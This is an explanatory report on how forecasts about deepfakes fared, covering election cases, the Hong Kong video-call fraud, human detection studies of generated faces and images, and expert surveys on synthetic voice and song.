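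Software had done far better in Rössler's experiment. The best program, a network called XceptionNet, was right on 99% of uncompressed frames and 81% of heavily compressed ones, compared with 69% and 59% for people. But it had trained on fakes made with the same four methods as those in the test. Such programs often lose much of their advantage on fakes unlike the ones they trained on, which may explain why people and software did about equally well in the 2022 comparison.

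All these viewers knew they were looking for fakes. *Diverse Misinformation* also tested people who had not been told to look for deepfakes, and they were right 51% of the time. Participants who already knew what a deepfake was did slightly better, but their answers were still only weakly related to the truth (a correlation of 0.08, where 1 is perfect). The warning may not explain the whole 15-point gap between 51% and 66%, because the two figures come from separate experiments.

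Li's forecast of six to twelve months was therefore too short. At the end of that period, people still caught many ordinary face swaps and could tell the researchers' best video fakes from real footage at better than chance. His earlier estimate of two to three years was also too short, since people who knew to look for fakes still caught most of the fake presidential speeches in the 2024 experiment described earlier.

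The Center for a New American Security's forecast did better if "fool" means fooling people who had no warning. By 2022, people without a warning were close to chance at spotting the face swaps in *Diverse Misinformation*. Two experiments described earlier also gave no warning, and the one with the Tom Cruise clip supports the forecast, while the one with the presidential speeches counts against it.

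### The 2018 wager on a deepfake scandal

In June 2018 a group of researchers bet on whether a deepfake would disturb an election that year. Tim Hwang, who directed the Harvard-MIT Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, arranged the wager and doubted that a deepfake would do so. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar at Yale, bet that one would. According to Climateer Investing's *Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018), the winners would get Manhattan cocktails if a deepfake disturbed an election and tropical tiki drinks if none did.

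Political Wire, quoting Wired, wrote that the bet required a deepfake to upset an electoral campaign somewhere in the world before the end of 2018 and to get more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. Because the bet measured harm by audience, it could have counted a video that more than 2 million people watched and disbelieved, but not one that fooled 50,000 voters in a close race.

The argument for yes was that people had both a motive and the tools to make deepfakes. Hwang himself granted that, with people already simulating Obama's voice and making fake Trump videos, it seemed obvious that someone would have a financial interest in using the technology. Free software let people make deepfakes without programming. A clip could reach a large audience. Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018) reported that a deepfake of Obama, made and voiced by the actor and director Jordan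 Peele, got more than 4.8 million views between April and September. The terms also covered every campaign in the world, so the yes side had many chances to win.

One argument for betting no, as Scientific American put the sceptical case, was that a deepfake still took time, resources and skill, while anyone could put a false caption on an old photograph. Fact-checkers could also usually expose a fake video by comparing it with other sources, so a fake speech by a well-known politician was unlikely to reach 2 million believing viewers before they exposed it. A yes was also less likely because a single video had to meet all of the bet's several conditions.

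Skeptics of the warnings about deepfakes appear to have been right about the 2018 US midterm elections. Hwang wrote in December 2018, in *Don't Worry About Deepfakes. Worry About Why People Fall for Them*, that the technology had not appeared in the midterms. InformationWeek found no credible evidence that deepfakes had affected them, and little sign of influence on elections elsewhere.

Some videos met part of the wager's terms. Peele's had enough views, but he had made it as a warning about fabricated video, and Obama was not running for office. In May 2018 a Flemish socialist party released a fake video of Trump telling Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The fake Trump admitted at the end that the video was not real, but it still fooled some online commenters, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers struggle to defend web against 'deepfake' videos* (2019). In Gabon,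 President Ali Bongo had been out of sight for so long that some people thought he was dead. When a video of him appeared, his opponents called it a deepfake. The wager did not cover this kind of harm, in which people doubt a video because they know deepfakes exist.

The video in which Pelosi seems to slur her words is perhaps the best evidence for Hwang's reasoning. It passed the bet's threshold of 2 million views the following year, and its maker didn't need a deepfake.

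### Hwang's 2020 forecast and the elections that followed

Hwang bet in his December 2018 article that deepfakes would not make a significant appearance in the 2020 US elections. Motionographer quoted John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution as expecting them to feature in those elections "in some way", a prediction almost any clip would satisfy. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at Berkeley, described to Knowable Magazine a convincing fake of a presidential candidate appearing on the eve of the 2020 or 2024 election. He attached no probability to this scenario, so it was not a forecast.

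In May 2020, six months before the US presidential election, NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga published Hwang's longer forecast, *Deepfakes* (Hwang, 2020). He wrote that state-of-the-art fakes required a large collection of footage, skilled people and up to eight processors costing thousands of dollars each. Propagandists could get similar results from "cheapfakes", media altered or misused by low-tech means. In one of his examples, people passed off a 1978 photograph of a Somali woman as a picture of the US congresswoman Ilhan Omar, who was born in 1982.

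Hwang expected the cost of deepfakes to fall as apps like Zao spread, but he didn't think this would flood society with believable fakes. A popular app leaves thousands of samples online that researchers can use to train detection software, so he thought the easiest fakes to make would also become the easiest to detect. Because detection programs fail most often on fakes from a new model, he concluded that the main danger came from states and other well-funded groups, which could build their own model and keep its output private until they released a single fake at a crucial moment. In the long run he expected a stalemate between forgers and detectors. He also expected disinformation campaigns to eventually adopt machine learning, and was surprised that they had not used it more.

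The 2020 election went as Hwang had bet. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, later wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that the fears about AI deepfakes raised before that vote had not come true.

The same fears returned in 2024, when better tools were available and dozens of countries voted. In *AI deepfakes could decide the election in November, experts warn*, Hetzner (2024) reported the concerns of two political consultants and noted that 44,000 votes in three swing states had decided the 2020 presidential race. Users of the forecasting platform Manifold were less worried. A copy of Manifold's question *Will there be a major deepfake scandal* showed a probability of 26%. To resolve Yes, the question required a deepfake that aimed to influence the US presidential election, reached at least 100,000 voters,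 and was still believed by many people after journalists had conclusively debunked it. Manifold's threshold was a twentieth of the 2018 wager's, but its rule about lasting belief was much stricter. If the question resolved No, the Brier score for the 26% forecast was about 0.07.

In January 2024, before the New Hampshire primary, automated phone calls in a cloned version of President Biden's voice urged people not to vote. By some estimates, the calls reached up to 25,000 voters. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators traced them to a political consultant, who said he had wanted to publicise the dangers of deepfakes. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. Nobody has shown how many people believed the call or stayed home because of it, and Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording.

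A case in Slovakia came closer to Farid's scenario. Days before a parliamentary election, people widely shared audio clips in which a voice resembling the liberal party leader's talked about raising the price of beer and rigging the vote. This left little time to correct the clips, as both Farid and Hwang had feared. But they were audio rather than video, and nobody has established whether they changed any votes.

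Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world that Wired magazine had collected, and judged whether each was meant to deceive. Thirty-nine were not, including satire, translations of speeches, and a voice clone openly used by a California candidate with laryngitis. For each of the other 39, they estimated that similar content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring an actor or a video editor. The News Literacy Project, which recorded false claims about the US election, found cheapfakes (misleading media made without AI) seven times as often as AI-generated material. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

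Other counts are also small. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 deepfakes connected with the 2024 elections, dating from September 2023 onward. According to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*, in May 2025 the International Panel on the Information Environment reported 215 cases of AI-generated deceptive election material across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, or about four per country.

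These figures probably understate the total, because they count only the fakes that somebody noticed. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that Wired's database may have many gaps. They were also checking their own earlier prediction that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, but their list of cases came from Wired, and the separate counts are of the same order of magnitude. It is hard to imagine a fake video reaching a large audience and changing many votes without any journalist, rival campaign or platform looking into it.

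Harm lagged far behind realism partly because video adds less to a lie than forecasters assumed. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) made new deepfakes with a professional actor and companies in the field, and found that people believed them about as much as the same kind of misinformation in text or audio. If a written lie works nearly as well, there is little reason to make a video. In a second task, people often dismissed a real video as fake when it showed a politician from their own party in a scandal.

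Legal risk also deterred some people from making deepfakes. Sahid SK, an Indian artist who makes AI content, told an interviewer for Michigan Public (2024) that he stuck to memes because candidates were less likely to sue over them. He thought fear of legal notices was the only reason India hadn't seen many deepfakes. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as Indian influencers and political consultants. They concluded that the word "deepfakes" had an outsized influence on what people defending against propaganda expected, and therefore on which countermeasures they prioritized.

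Some people who had raised the alarm changed their minds. Michael Osborne of Oxford warned in late 2023 against people who minimised the risk. He later said, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy*, that AI would be to misinformation what a snowball is to the ocean. The article also named Hwang among those who now looked prescient.

Hwang's forecast holds up well on cheapfakes but less well on who would make the dangerous fakes. A lone consultant, not a state with its own model, made the best-known American one. Software has also not clearly made common fakes easy to catch. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, compared 200 people with 95 detection programs on a standard collection of deepfakes and a new set of everyday scenes filmed on mobile phones. People did better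 than the programs on both sets, by a wider margin on the phone videos. Hwang's argument concerned programs trained on many samples from one particular app, so this was not a direct test of it, but the result suggests that automatic detection is a weaker defence than he hoped.

Political deepfakes have since become more common. In April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* described their spread ahead of that year's US midterm elections. Most state laws on political deepfakes only require campaigns to disclose their use of AI, and Sarah Kreps of Cornell told the magazine that legislation was likely to address "yesterday's problems". The 2024 cases showed that more fakes don't necessarily deceive more voters.

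### Bateman's scenarios and the Hong Kong video call

Almost all the early warnings were about politics. Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examined the threat to finance in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System* (2020), drawing on a discussion Carnegie held that February with more than thirty experts from finance, technology companies and regulators. He judged the threat to be low at the time and found the experts sharply divided about its growth. Some ranked deepfakes among the most serious technology problems for the industry and expected them to erode trust across the financial system. Others thought the danger was overhyped because banks could adapt the checks they already used. Only a handful of cases had been documented, too few to settle the disagreement.

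Bateman sorted ten scenarios by audience and compared each with the way criminals already did the same thing, but gave no dates or probabilities. In six, a forger publishes a fake for a mass audience, such as a clip of a chief executive's supposed private remarks that lowers a share price. In the other four, a forger sends a fake privately to one person, such as a payroll officer. Bateman called these "narrowcast" fakes and thought they deserved more attention, because phone calls and messages don't pass through platforms where moderators or fact-checkers might see them.

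Bateman's priorities included fake phone calls in a cloned voice. A leading company in the field said it could clone a voice convincingly from five minutes of recorded speech and passably from one minute, so criminals could target people who weren't famous. Victims might blame any oddity on a bad connection. But the caller had to plan each call and type the words in real time, while a single phishing email could go to thousands of people. Skilled impersonators could also imitate a voice without software. Americans reported losing $667 million to imposter scams in 2019, when scammers made little use of AI. Bateman concluded that deepfakes were unlikely to replace the usual methods of identity theft, but could become powerful extra tools for the most sophisticated criminals.

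A fraud in Hong Kong fits that description closely. An employee of the British engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million to criminals who had used deepfakes to pose as the firm's chief financial officer on a video call. The case became public in early 2024, although Commonwealth Club (2025), a public-affairs forum in California, dates the transfer to 2023. The sum equals nearly 4% of the losses to imposter scams that Americans reported in 2019.

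As Bateman had expected, the criminals used a private channel and impersonated a trusted colleague. But he had described a fake phone call, and they used video, which he had treated mainly as a tool for reaching mass audiences. The fraud was also a real-life version of the unwarned test, with one viewer who had a reason to believe the video. The case doesn't show how often such calls fail, because companies have little reason to publicise attempts that employees see through.

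The difference between scams and political lies helps to explain why fraud and elections turned out differently. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside four scam videos in their 2024 collection because they thought the two worked differently, and that a more sophisticated video could make a scam more convincing. A voter sees a clip among many others, usually already has a preference, and may hear it debunked before election day, whereas the employee in Hong Kong had to be fooled only once, with nobody else watching.

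## Still images: forecasts and detection studies, 2019 to 2026

Most early warnings concerned video, but by 2019 people in a controlled test already could not tell small generated portraits from photographs. By 2022 the same was true of larger portraits. Pictures of everyday scenes took longer, and in a 2026 test people still did somewhat better than chance against the best generator the researchers tried.

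### Why faces came first

StyleGAN, which researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia introduced in 2018, is a GAN that generates a face in stages. A small network converts a list of random numbers into a set of controls, and a different list produces a different person. The generator starts from a grid four cells wide and doubles its resolution repeatedly, up to 1,024 pixels. The controls set the pose and the outline of the head at the coarse sizes, and the colouring and skin texture at the fine ones. Users can also keep the controls close to their average, a setting called truncation, which produces more typical faces with fewer flaws but less variety.

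StyleGAN learned from 70,000 portraits, cropped and aligned so that the eyes and mouth fell in roughly the same place. This made its task easier, because it only had to learn how faces differ. A network that draws street scenes must learn what cars, dogs and shop signs look like from any angle, and how they fit together.

Diffusion models can learn from a much messier collection of pictures. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures, and the model learns to estimate the noise so it can be subtracted. The pictures don't need to be aligned, so developers can use enormous numbers of them from the web. The model can then draw a harbour or a wedding, but it has to get everything in the scene right.

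*HYPE* (Zhou, Gordon and colleagues, 2019) measured how much a picture's subject affected people's ability to spot fakes in the GAN years. Thirty people judged each generator. Each saw 50 real and 50 generated pictures with no time limit, knew that half were fake, and earned two cents for every correct answer. To take part, they had to get at least 65% of both real and fake pictures right on an earlier test, so they were probably better at spotting fakes than the general public. The table shows results with truncation, and d' is calculated from the two rates.

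| Generated pictures | Photographs of the subject in the collection | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN faces, 64 pixels wide | 202,000 | 38% | 39% | −0.04 |
| StyleGAN faces, 1,024 pixels wide | 70,000 | 72% | 27% | 1.19 |
| BigGAN lemons, 128 pixels wide | about 1,300 | 78% | 15% | 1.82 |
| BigGAN French horns, 128 pixels wide | about 1,300 | 91% | 6% | 2.94 |
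| BigGAN baseball players, 128 pixels wide | about 1,300 | 98% | 2% | 4.15 |

Judges called small StyleGAN faces fake about as often as small real ones. StyleGAN therefore passed the best-system test in 2019, but only at thumbnail size, where even real faces show little detail. At full size, judges caught 72% of the fakes.

BigGAN and StyleGAN have different designs, so the table alone can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the generator. But Zhou and colleagues also tested a StyleGAN trained on 60,000 tiny pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals, and its pictures were much less convincing than StyleGAN's faces. Judges were wrong about 23.3% of the object pictures, compared with 50.7% of the small faces, although the object pictures were only half as wide and should have been easier to fake.

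### Faces that people find more real than real ones

StyleGAN2, the next version, made fake faces hard to tell from photographs even at larger sizes. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, matched 400 StyleGAN2 faces with 400 photographs of people of similar age, race, gender and appearance. The 315 paid participants each judged 128 faces, one at a time, and were right 48.2% of the time. Another 219 people, who learned about common flaws in synthetic faces beforehand and got feedback after every face, reached only 59.0%.

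In a third experiment, 223 people rated the faces for trustworthiness from 1 to 7, and generated faces scored 7.7% higher on average than real ones. Smiling can't explain the difference, because more of the real faces were smiling (65.5% against 58.8%), according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. Nightingale and Farid suggested that generated faces resemble the average face, which people tend to trust.

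Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) reanalysed Nightingale and Farid's data in *AI Hyperrealism* and found that the results differed by the race of the face. Participants judged 69.5% of the White generated faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White real ones. For other faces the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%, about what guessing would produce. Miller and colleagues then showed the White faces to 124 White Americans, who judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human. The average d' was −0.49, which means that participants could see a difference but tended to mistake generated faces for real ones and real ones for generated.

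The researchers reasoned that StyleGAN2's White faces would lie closer to the average face than real people's faces do, because about 69% of the faces in its training photographs were White and a GAN tends to reproduce whatever is most common in its training data. To test this, they asked 610 new participants to rate each face on one of 14 qualities, without telling them that some faces were generated. Participants rated the generated faces as more average, more familiar, better proportioned and less memorable than the real ones.

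People took good proportions, familiarity and a forgettable look as signs of a real human, but in this set they were signs of a fake. They read some other cues correctly, including symmetry and attractiveness, but the misread cues outweighed them. A simple program that used only the 14 ratings sorted 94% of the faces correctly, so people could perceive the differences between real and fake faces.

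This account is convincing for StyleGAN2, the only generator the researchers tested, but may not extend to others. They also excluded faces with obvious flaws, which made the fakes more convincing. The effect has appeared in other experiments, though, and *When fakes feel real* found it was stronger in older adults.

People are also poor judges of their own ability. In the experiment by Miller and colleagues, participants who made more mistakes about generated faces were more confident. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes a later Australian study of 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers" with exceptional memory for faces. Even some super-recognisers were fooled. In the same article, Gilbert (2026) attributed the general overconfidence to outdated visual cues.

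Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, drew on the averageness finding to teach people to use their overall impression of a face instead of looking for flaws. According to Macdonald (2026), in *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces*, this training nearly doubled how accurately people spotted generated faces. Such a large gain is possible because people's initial accuracy is low. In the 2023 experiment, they caught only about a third of the generated faces.

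*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 51 experiments from 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants. Average accuracy was 56.1%, above chance, and people were better at recognising real faces than fakes. Accuracy was 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve people's detection. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviewed nine studies of realistic fake faces and concluded that untrained people are often near chance on the better ones.

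The pooled figure is a fair summary of how people have done at this task, but it can't show whether any system has passed the best-system test, because it averages over generators of very different quality. Stockner and colleagues also found large differences between studies. StyleGAN2 had already passed the test for portraits by 2022.

Generated faces were also fooling people outside the laboratory by then. Before the 2020 US election, a 17-year-old invented a candidate for Congress and gave him a Twitter account with a portrait from a website that displays StyleGAN faces. Twitter verified the account, as Nightingale and Farid recount.

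### Photographs of everything else

Text-to-image models extended the question from portraits to photographs of any subject. In an early test, *Seeing is not always believing* (2023), people recognised 66.9% of the real photographs as real and mistook 44.2% of the generated images for photographs. That gives a d' of about 0.58, so people could tell the two apart, but not reliably.

Microsoft researchers collected far more answers with an online quiz, "Real or Not". *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 287,000 judgments by some 12,500 players in the first week of August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures drawn at random from about 350 real and 700 generated ones. The generators included DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6 and Stable Diffusion, and the researchers added some older GAN faces.

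Quiz players judged 62% of the pictures correctly. They caught 63% of the fakes and called about 41% of the real photographs fake, a figure calculated from the published totals. The researchers aimed for ordinary output rather than the most deceptive pictures, so the quiz comes close to the typical-output test. But they also chose a mix of easy and hard images for each generator, so the result doesn't cleanly measure how well players could judge what the generators usually produced.

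The fakes that players caught less than half the time were GAN faces and "inpaintings", real photographs in which a model had replaced one object. Roca and colleagues thought the GAN faces were harder to spot because they looked like amateur snapshots, while players had learned to recognise the glossy style of Midjourney and DALL-E. Judging by style also led players to reject real pictures. The photograph that fooled them most often, which only 12.6% judged correctly, was a real one of US troops in Afghanistan, with odd light and helicopter blades frozen by a fast shutter.

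Players did best on pictures of people and worst on natural and urban landscapes. This is consistent with faces having been mastered first, because that early success came from GANs that drew only portraits, a narrow task. Among pictures from a general-purpose model, fake portraits are easier to spot than fake landscapes, since viewers know exactly how a face should look and have no such expectations about a hillside.

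### Why hands and text lagged

Image generators had less trouble with landscapes than with things that follow strict rules. A slightly wrong nose usually still looks plausible, but anyone can count six fingers on a hand, and a single wrong letter can spoil a shop sign. Hands also bend in many ways, hide behind objects and take up little space in most photographs, so training images show them less consistently than aligned faces. Shadows and reflections are hard for a related reason, because they have to match distant parts of the picture.

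In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) describe a 30-minute lesson they built around five kinds of flaw in AI-generated images: impossible anatomy, an over-polished style, objects or lettering that could not work, breaches of physics, and scenes that made no cultural sense. In 2024 they gave it to 32 US government analysts, each of whom judged 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 different ones after it.

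The analysts were right 72% of the time at first, no better than the public on a larger set of the same images. In that larger test, more than 50,000 people caught 76% of the fakes and recognised 74% of the real photographs, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are We Any Good at Spotting AI Fakes*. The lesson raised the analysts' accuracy by nine percentage points, although with so few analysts the true gain could be from about three to 15 points. Most of the gain came from real photographs, which they had been too quick to reject.

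In 2026, an expert told CBS News' *Can you spot an AI image?* that distorted fingers and other obvious signs of AI generation had largely disappeared. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) singled out text and general realism as strengths of two recent models, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. It tested detection software rather than people, and the software struggled with natural textures. In that category, one program labeled 80.6% of real photographs fake and missed 61.1% of the images generated by GPT Image 2.

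Receipts are the best test of whether people can still use text as a clue to fake images. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, studied the kinds of photographs people submit in small legal disputes, such as a dented car, spoiled food or a shop receipt. People caught 70.9% of the fake receipts, a higher share than in most other categories, but they also called 51.3% of the real receipts fake, the highest false alarm rate in the study. The d' for receipts comes to about 0.52, the lowest of the ten categories. Viewers seem to have stayed suspicious of printed text after that suspicion stopped being a good guide, though each rate is based on fewer than 150 judgments.

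### The newest generators

Tan and colleagues started from 200 real photographs, had a language model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to six generators. They kept the first complete picture from each, without hand-picking, and 136 people judged 20 pictures each. The participants knew that some were fake and could not zoom in. The six systems gave very different results:

| Generator | Detection rate | d' |
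|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image (Google) | 48.5% | 0.33 |
| Flux 2 Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 0.43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) | 62.4% | 0.68 |
| Hunyuan Image 3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 1.32 |
| Qwen Image Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 1.84 |

The d' values use the false alarm rate for all real photographs, 35.8%. People who were guessing would have called generated pictures fake as often as real ones, about 36% of the time. Participants called even the best generator's pictures fake 48.5% of the time, and the gap of nearly 13 points is well outside sampling error. None of the six generators therefore passed the best-system test, although Gemini 3 Pro Image came close. The researchers described performance on the two strongest generators as indistinguishable from chance because the detection rates are close to 50%, but that comparison is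 misleading when guessing would have produced a rate of about 36%.

Inspecting a picture for longer did not make people more accurate. They were right about 72% of the pictures they answered fastest and about 61% of those they answered slowest, probably because they spent the most time on the hardest ones. Four AI models that judged the same pictures never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image.

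A forger who chooses pictures carefully can do better than the table suggests. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) generated pictures of men and women with Midjourney v7 and kept only the most realistic. In 233 sessions of 20 pictures, 165 people were right 53.8% of the time. They called 51.8% of the fakes and 44.2% of the real photographs fake, for a d' of about 0.19. The fakes were still slightly distinguishable from the real photographs, but most people would not notice so small a difference.

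Portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, two leading systems of July 2025, were much easier to spot than StyleGAN2's faces. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, 1,664 people judged a mix of these portraits and real ones between August 2025 and January 2026, and were right 85.2% of the time. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reanalysed the answers and found that people had caught 80.4% of the ChatGPT-4o portraits and 88.9% of those from Imagen 3, while calling about 14% of the real ones fake.

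Style probably helped participants identify the generated images. Many said they looked for a painting-like appearance or an odd texture, and those who used these cues on their phones scored higher. Accuracy on phones fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, so a group's average depends a good deal on how old its members are. A system's default portraits can also be easier to spot than its best ones. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, reached the opposite conclusion about generated pictures of people the viewers knew.

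The next table sets the main tests of diffusion-era images side by side, with d' calculated from the overall rates.

| Test | Pictures | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing is not always believing* | Many subjects | 56% | 33% | 0.58 |
| Kellogg Insight (2024 experiment) | People, alone and in groups | 76% | 26% | 1.35 |
| Roca and colleagues | Many subjects | 63% | about 41% | 0.55 |
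| Pavão | People, hand-picked | 52% | 44% | 0.19 |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | Portraits | 85% | 14% | 2.09 |
| Tan and colleagues | Damaged goods, receipts, everyday scenes | 65% | 36% | 0.76 |

Detection rates did not fall steadily, although the generators improved throughout. The choice of pictures, viewers and real photographs affects the rates more than a year or two of progress does, so measuring a trend requires a study that holds these constant. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, by Das of the research group Epoch AI, compared generations of models directly. US adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 54% of the time.

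All of these viewers had been warned to expect fakes. An incident in England shows what can happen when people have not. After a minor earthquake in December 2025, somebody posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Kamali and colleagues report that Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services. The company may have doubted the picture, but it could not safely run trains without checking.

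### Forecasts about still images

The researchers who ran these tests often predicted the technology's direction without giving dates. Zhou and colleagues saw "substantial opportunity for improvement" in 2019, when the best full-size faces fooled judges about a quarter of the time. StyleGAN2 achieved that improvement for portraits within three years. In 2023, *Seeing is not always believing* predicted that future models could narrow the remaining gap between real and generated images, which the Epoch AI comparison supports. Both statements were right about the direction, but they were consistent with success in either two years or twenty.

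The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers, described earlier, gave no date for when generated photographs would fool people, because none of its 32 tasks involved them. A single date would also have hidden the difference between subjects, since a forecast of 2022 would have been right for portraits but wrong for street scenes.

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader $100 that by June 2025 an image model would be able to follow complicated descriptions. The bet did not test whether the images could fool people. Early text-to-image systems often mixed up the parts of a request, for example by putting a hat on the wrong character. The test had five prompts, including one for a stained-glass woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth. The model would get ten attempts at each prompt, and Alexander would win if at least one attempt was right in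 every detail for at least three of the five.

Scott Alexander declared victory in his 2022 bet on AI image generation after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected that the details were wrong, and he agreed to wait. In 2025 he announced that ChatGPT's GPT-4o image generator had met the terms. Unlike most forecasts in this field, the bet had a date, written criteria and an outcome, but it did not test whether images could fool people. The prompts asked for stained glass, an oil painting, digital art, a 3D render and pixel art, none of which anyone would mistake for a photograph.

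Alexander's later test did concern deception, but it measured whether AI pictures could pass as human art, which they can do without looking realistic. In 2024 he asked his readers to sort 50 pictures into human art and AI art. About 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60%. His blog often discusses AI, so his readers probably knew more about it than most people, which should have raised the score. But many of the AI pictures came from enthusiasts who had picked their best work.

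## Voice and song: forecasts and detection studies, 2019 to 2026

Voice is the only kind of synthetic media for which experts predicted when AI would reach something close to a measurable threshold. The machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey gave a median forecast of 2025 for synthetic speech that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's recording, and 2027 for a synthetic song that passes for a particular artist's. Other researchers answered the voice question in 2019 and both questions in 2022 and 2023. By 2025, ordinary listeners could barely tell the best commercial voice clones from real people in short clips, but fooling an expert listener, as the survey question required, is harder.

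### The late-2019 survey

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences in September and October 2019. The survey contacted 2,652 people and used the forecasts of 296, each of whom judged three milestones. The voice milestone had the same wording as in 2016, but the 2016 respondents forecast when the task would be "feasible" for a top laboratory, whereas those in 2019 forecast when somebody would have "achieved and made public" the result. The new condition is easier to check but harder to meet, because a laboratory may be able to build something and never do so.

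Even so, the forecast dates were earlier than in 2016. The 20 people who answered in years gave a median of one year for a 10% chance, three years for a 50% chance and ten years for a 90% chance. That put the 50% chance in late 2022, three years away, whereas the median in 2016 had been ten years. The 18 people who answered in probabilities gave a median of 95% for success within ten years, and none gave less than 50%.

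Zhang and colleagues argue that, because the 2019 condition was harder to meet, an earlier date can only mean that researchers had become more optimistic. That holds for researchers as a whole only if the two small samples represent them, and at least a quarter of the 20 still said ten years, as many respondents had in 2016. When Zhang and colleagues tested each milestone separately, they found no significant change for voice. They also went back to people who had taken the 2016 survey. Six of them gave years for the voice task, and their median for an even chance was seven years, which points to 2026. Six answers are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to read the three-year median as a general change of mind.

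The 2019 questionnaire left out the artist-imitation song but included a song that reaches the US Top 40. The median forecast for the Top 40 song, from 14 people, was five and a half years, compared with ten in 2016.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the original questions between June and August 2022, and 738 of about 4,271 NeurIPS and ICML authors responded. AI Impacts warns against comparing the results directly with those of 2019, because Zhang and colleagues had reworded many questions and small changes in wording can shift these forecasts substantially.

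For the next, much larger round in October 2023, AI Impacts contacted authors from six publication venues instead of two and offered them $50 each. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 2,778 people responded, or 15% of those with working addresses. Each judged four of 39 tasks, so a task received around 250 estimates, compared with 43 for the voice task in 2016. Adding venues hardly changed the answers, as authors from the two original conferences and those from the four new venues differed by less than a month on both the voice and song tasks.

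Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reported at least an even chance of the artist-imitation song by 2028. They plotted the median for the voice task but did not print its value. Their chart orders tasks from soonest to latest, with the voice task sixth and the song eleventh, so the voice median is also 2028 or earlier.

The 2016 respondents had also put the song in 2027, so seven years of rapid progress in synthetic audio had not brought the researchers' date forward. In the final version of the paper (October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey and found that 15 had moved later. Habit may explain part of the delay. People answer in years from the day of the survey, so a researcher who says "five years" in two successive surveys has postponed the event without deciding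 to.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, forecasts given in years became about 1.9 years shorter for the voice task and 2.4 years shorter for the song. Both differences could be due to chance, and the sixteen months between the surveys account for most of each. The final paper relies on answers from October 2023, so it doesn't show how researchers reacted to later voice and music generators.

The 2023 respondents agreed more about harm than about dates. Of the 1,345 who rated eleven AI-related scenarios for the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and no other scenario scored higher.

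### Did respondents know what machines could already do?

Some readers of the 2022 data thought the forecasts were close to worthless. Respondents had predicted that several milestones were about five years away, including some that ChatGPT met a few months later and at least one that, in these readers' view, a machine had met before the survey opened. These readers put little trust in predictions from researchers who didn't know what machines could already do.

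The 2023 results support this complaint. AI Impacts kept every task from 2016, whether or not it considered the task done, and the respondents' ordering can be compared with Zhang and colleagues' earlier account of which milestones were complete.

| Place among the 39 tasks, soonest first | Task | Status according to Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Done in July 2019 |
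| 6 | Recording that passes for a voice actor's | Perhaps feasible by 2022, but untested |
| 11 | Song that passes for a particular artist's | Not in the 2019 survey |
| 22 | Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Done in March 2020 |

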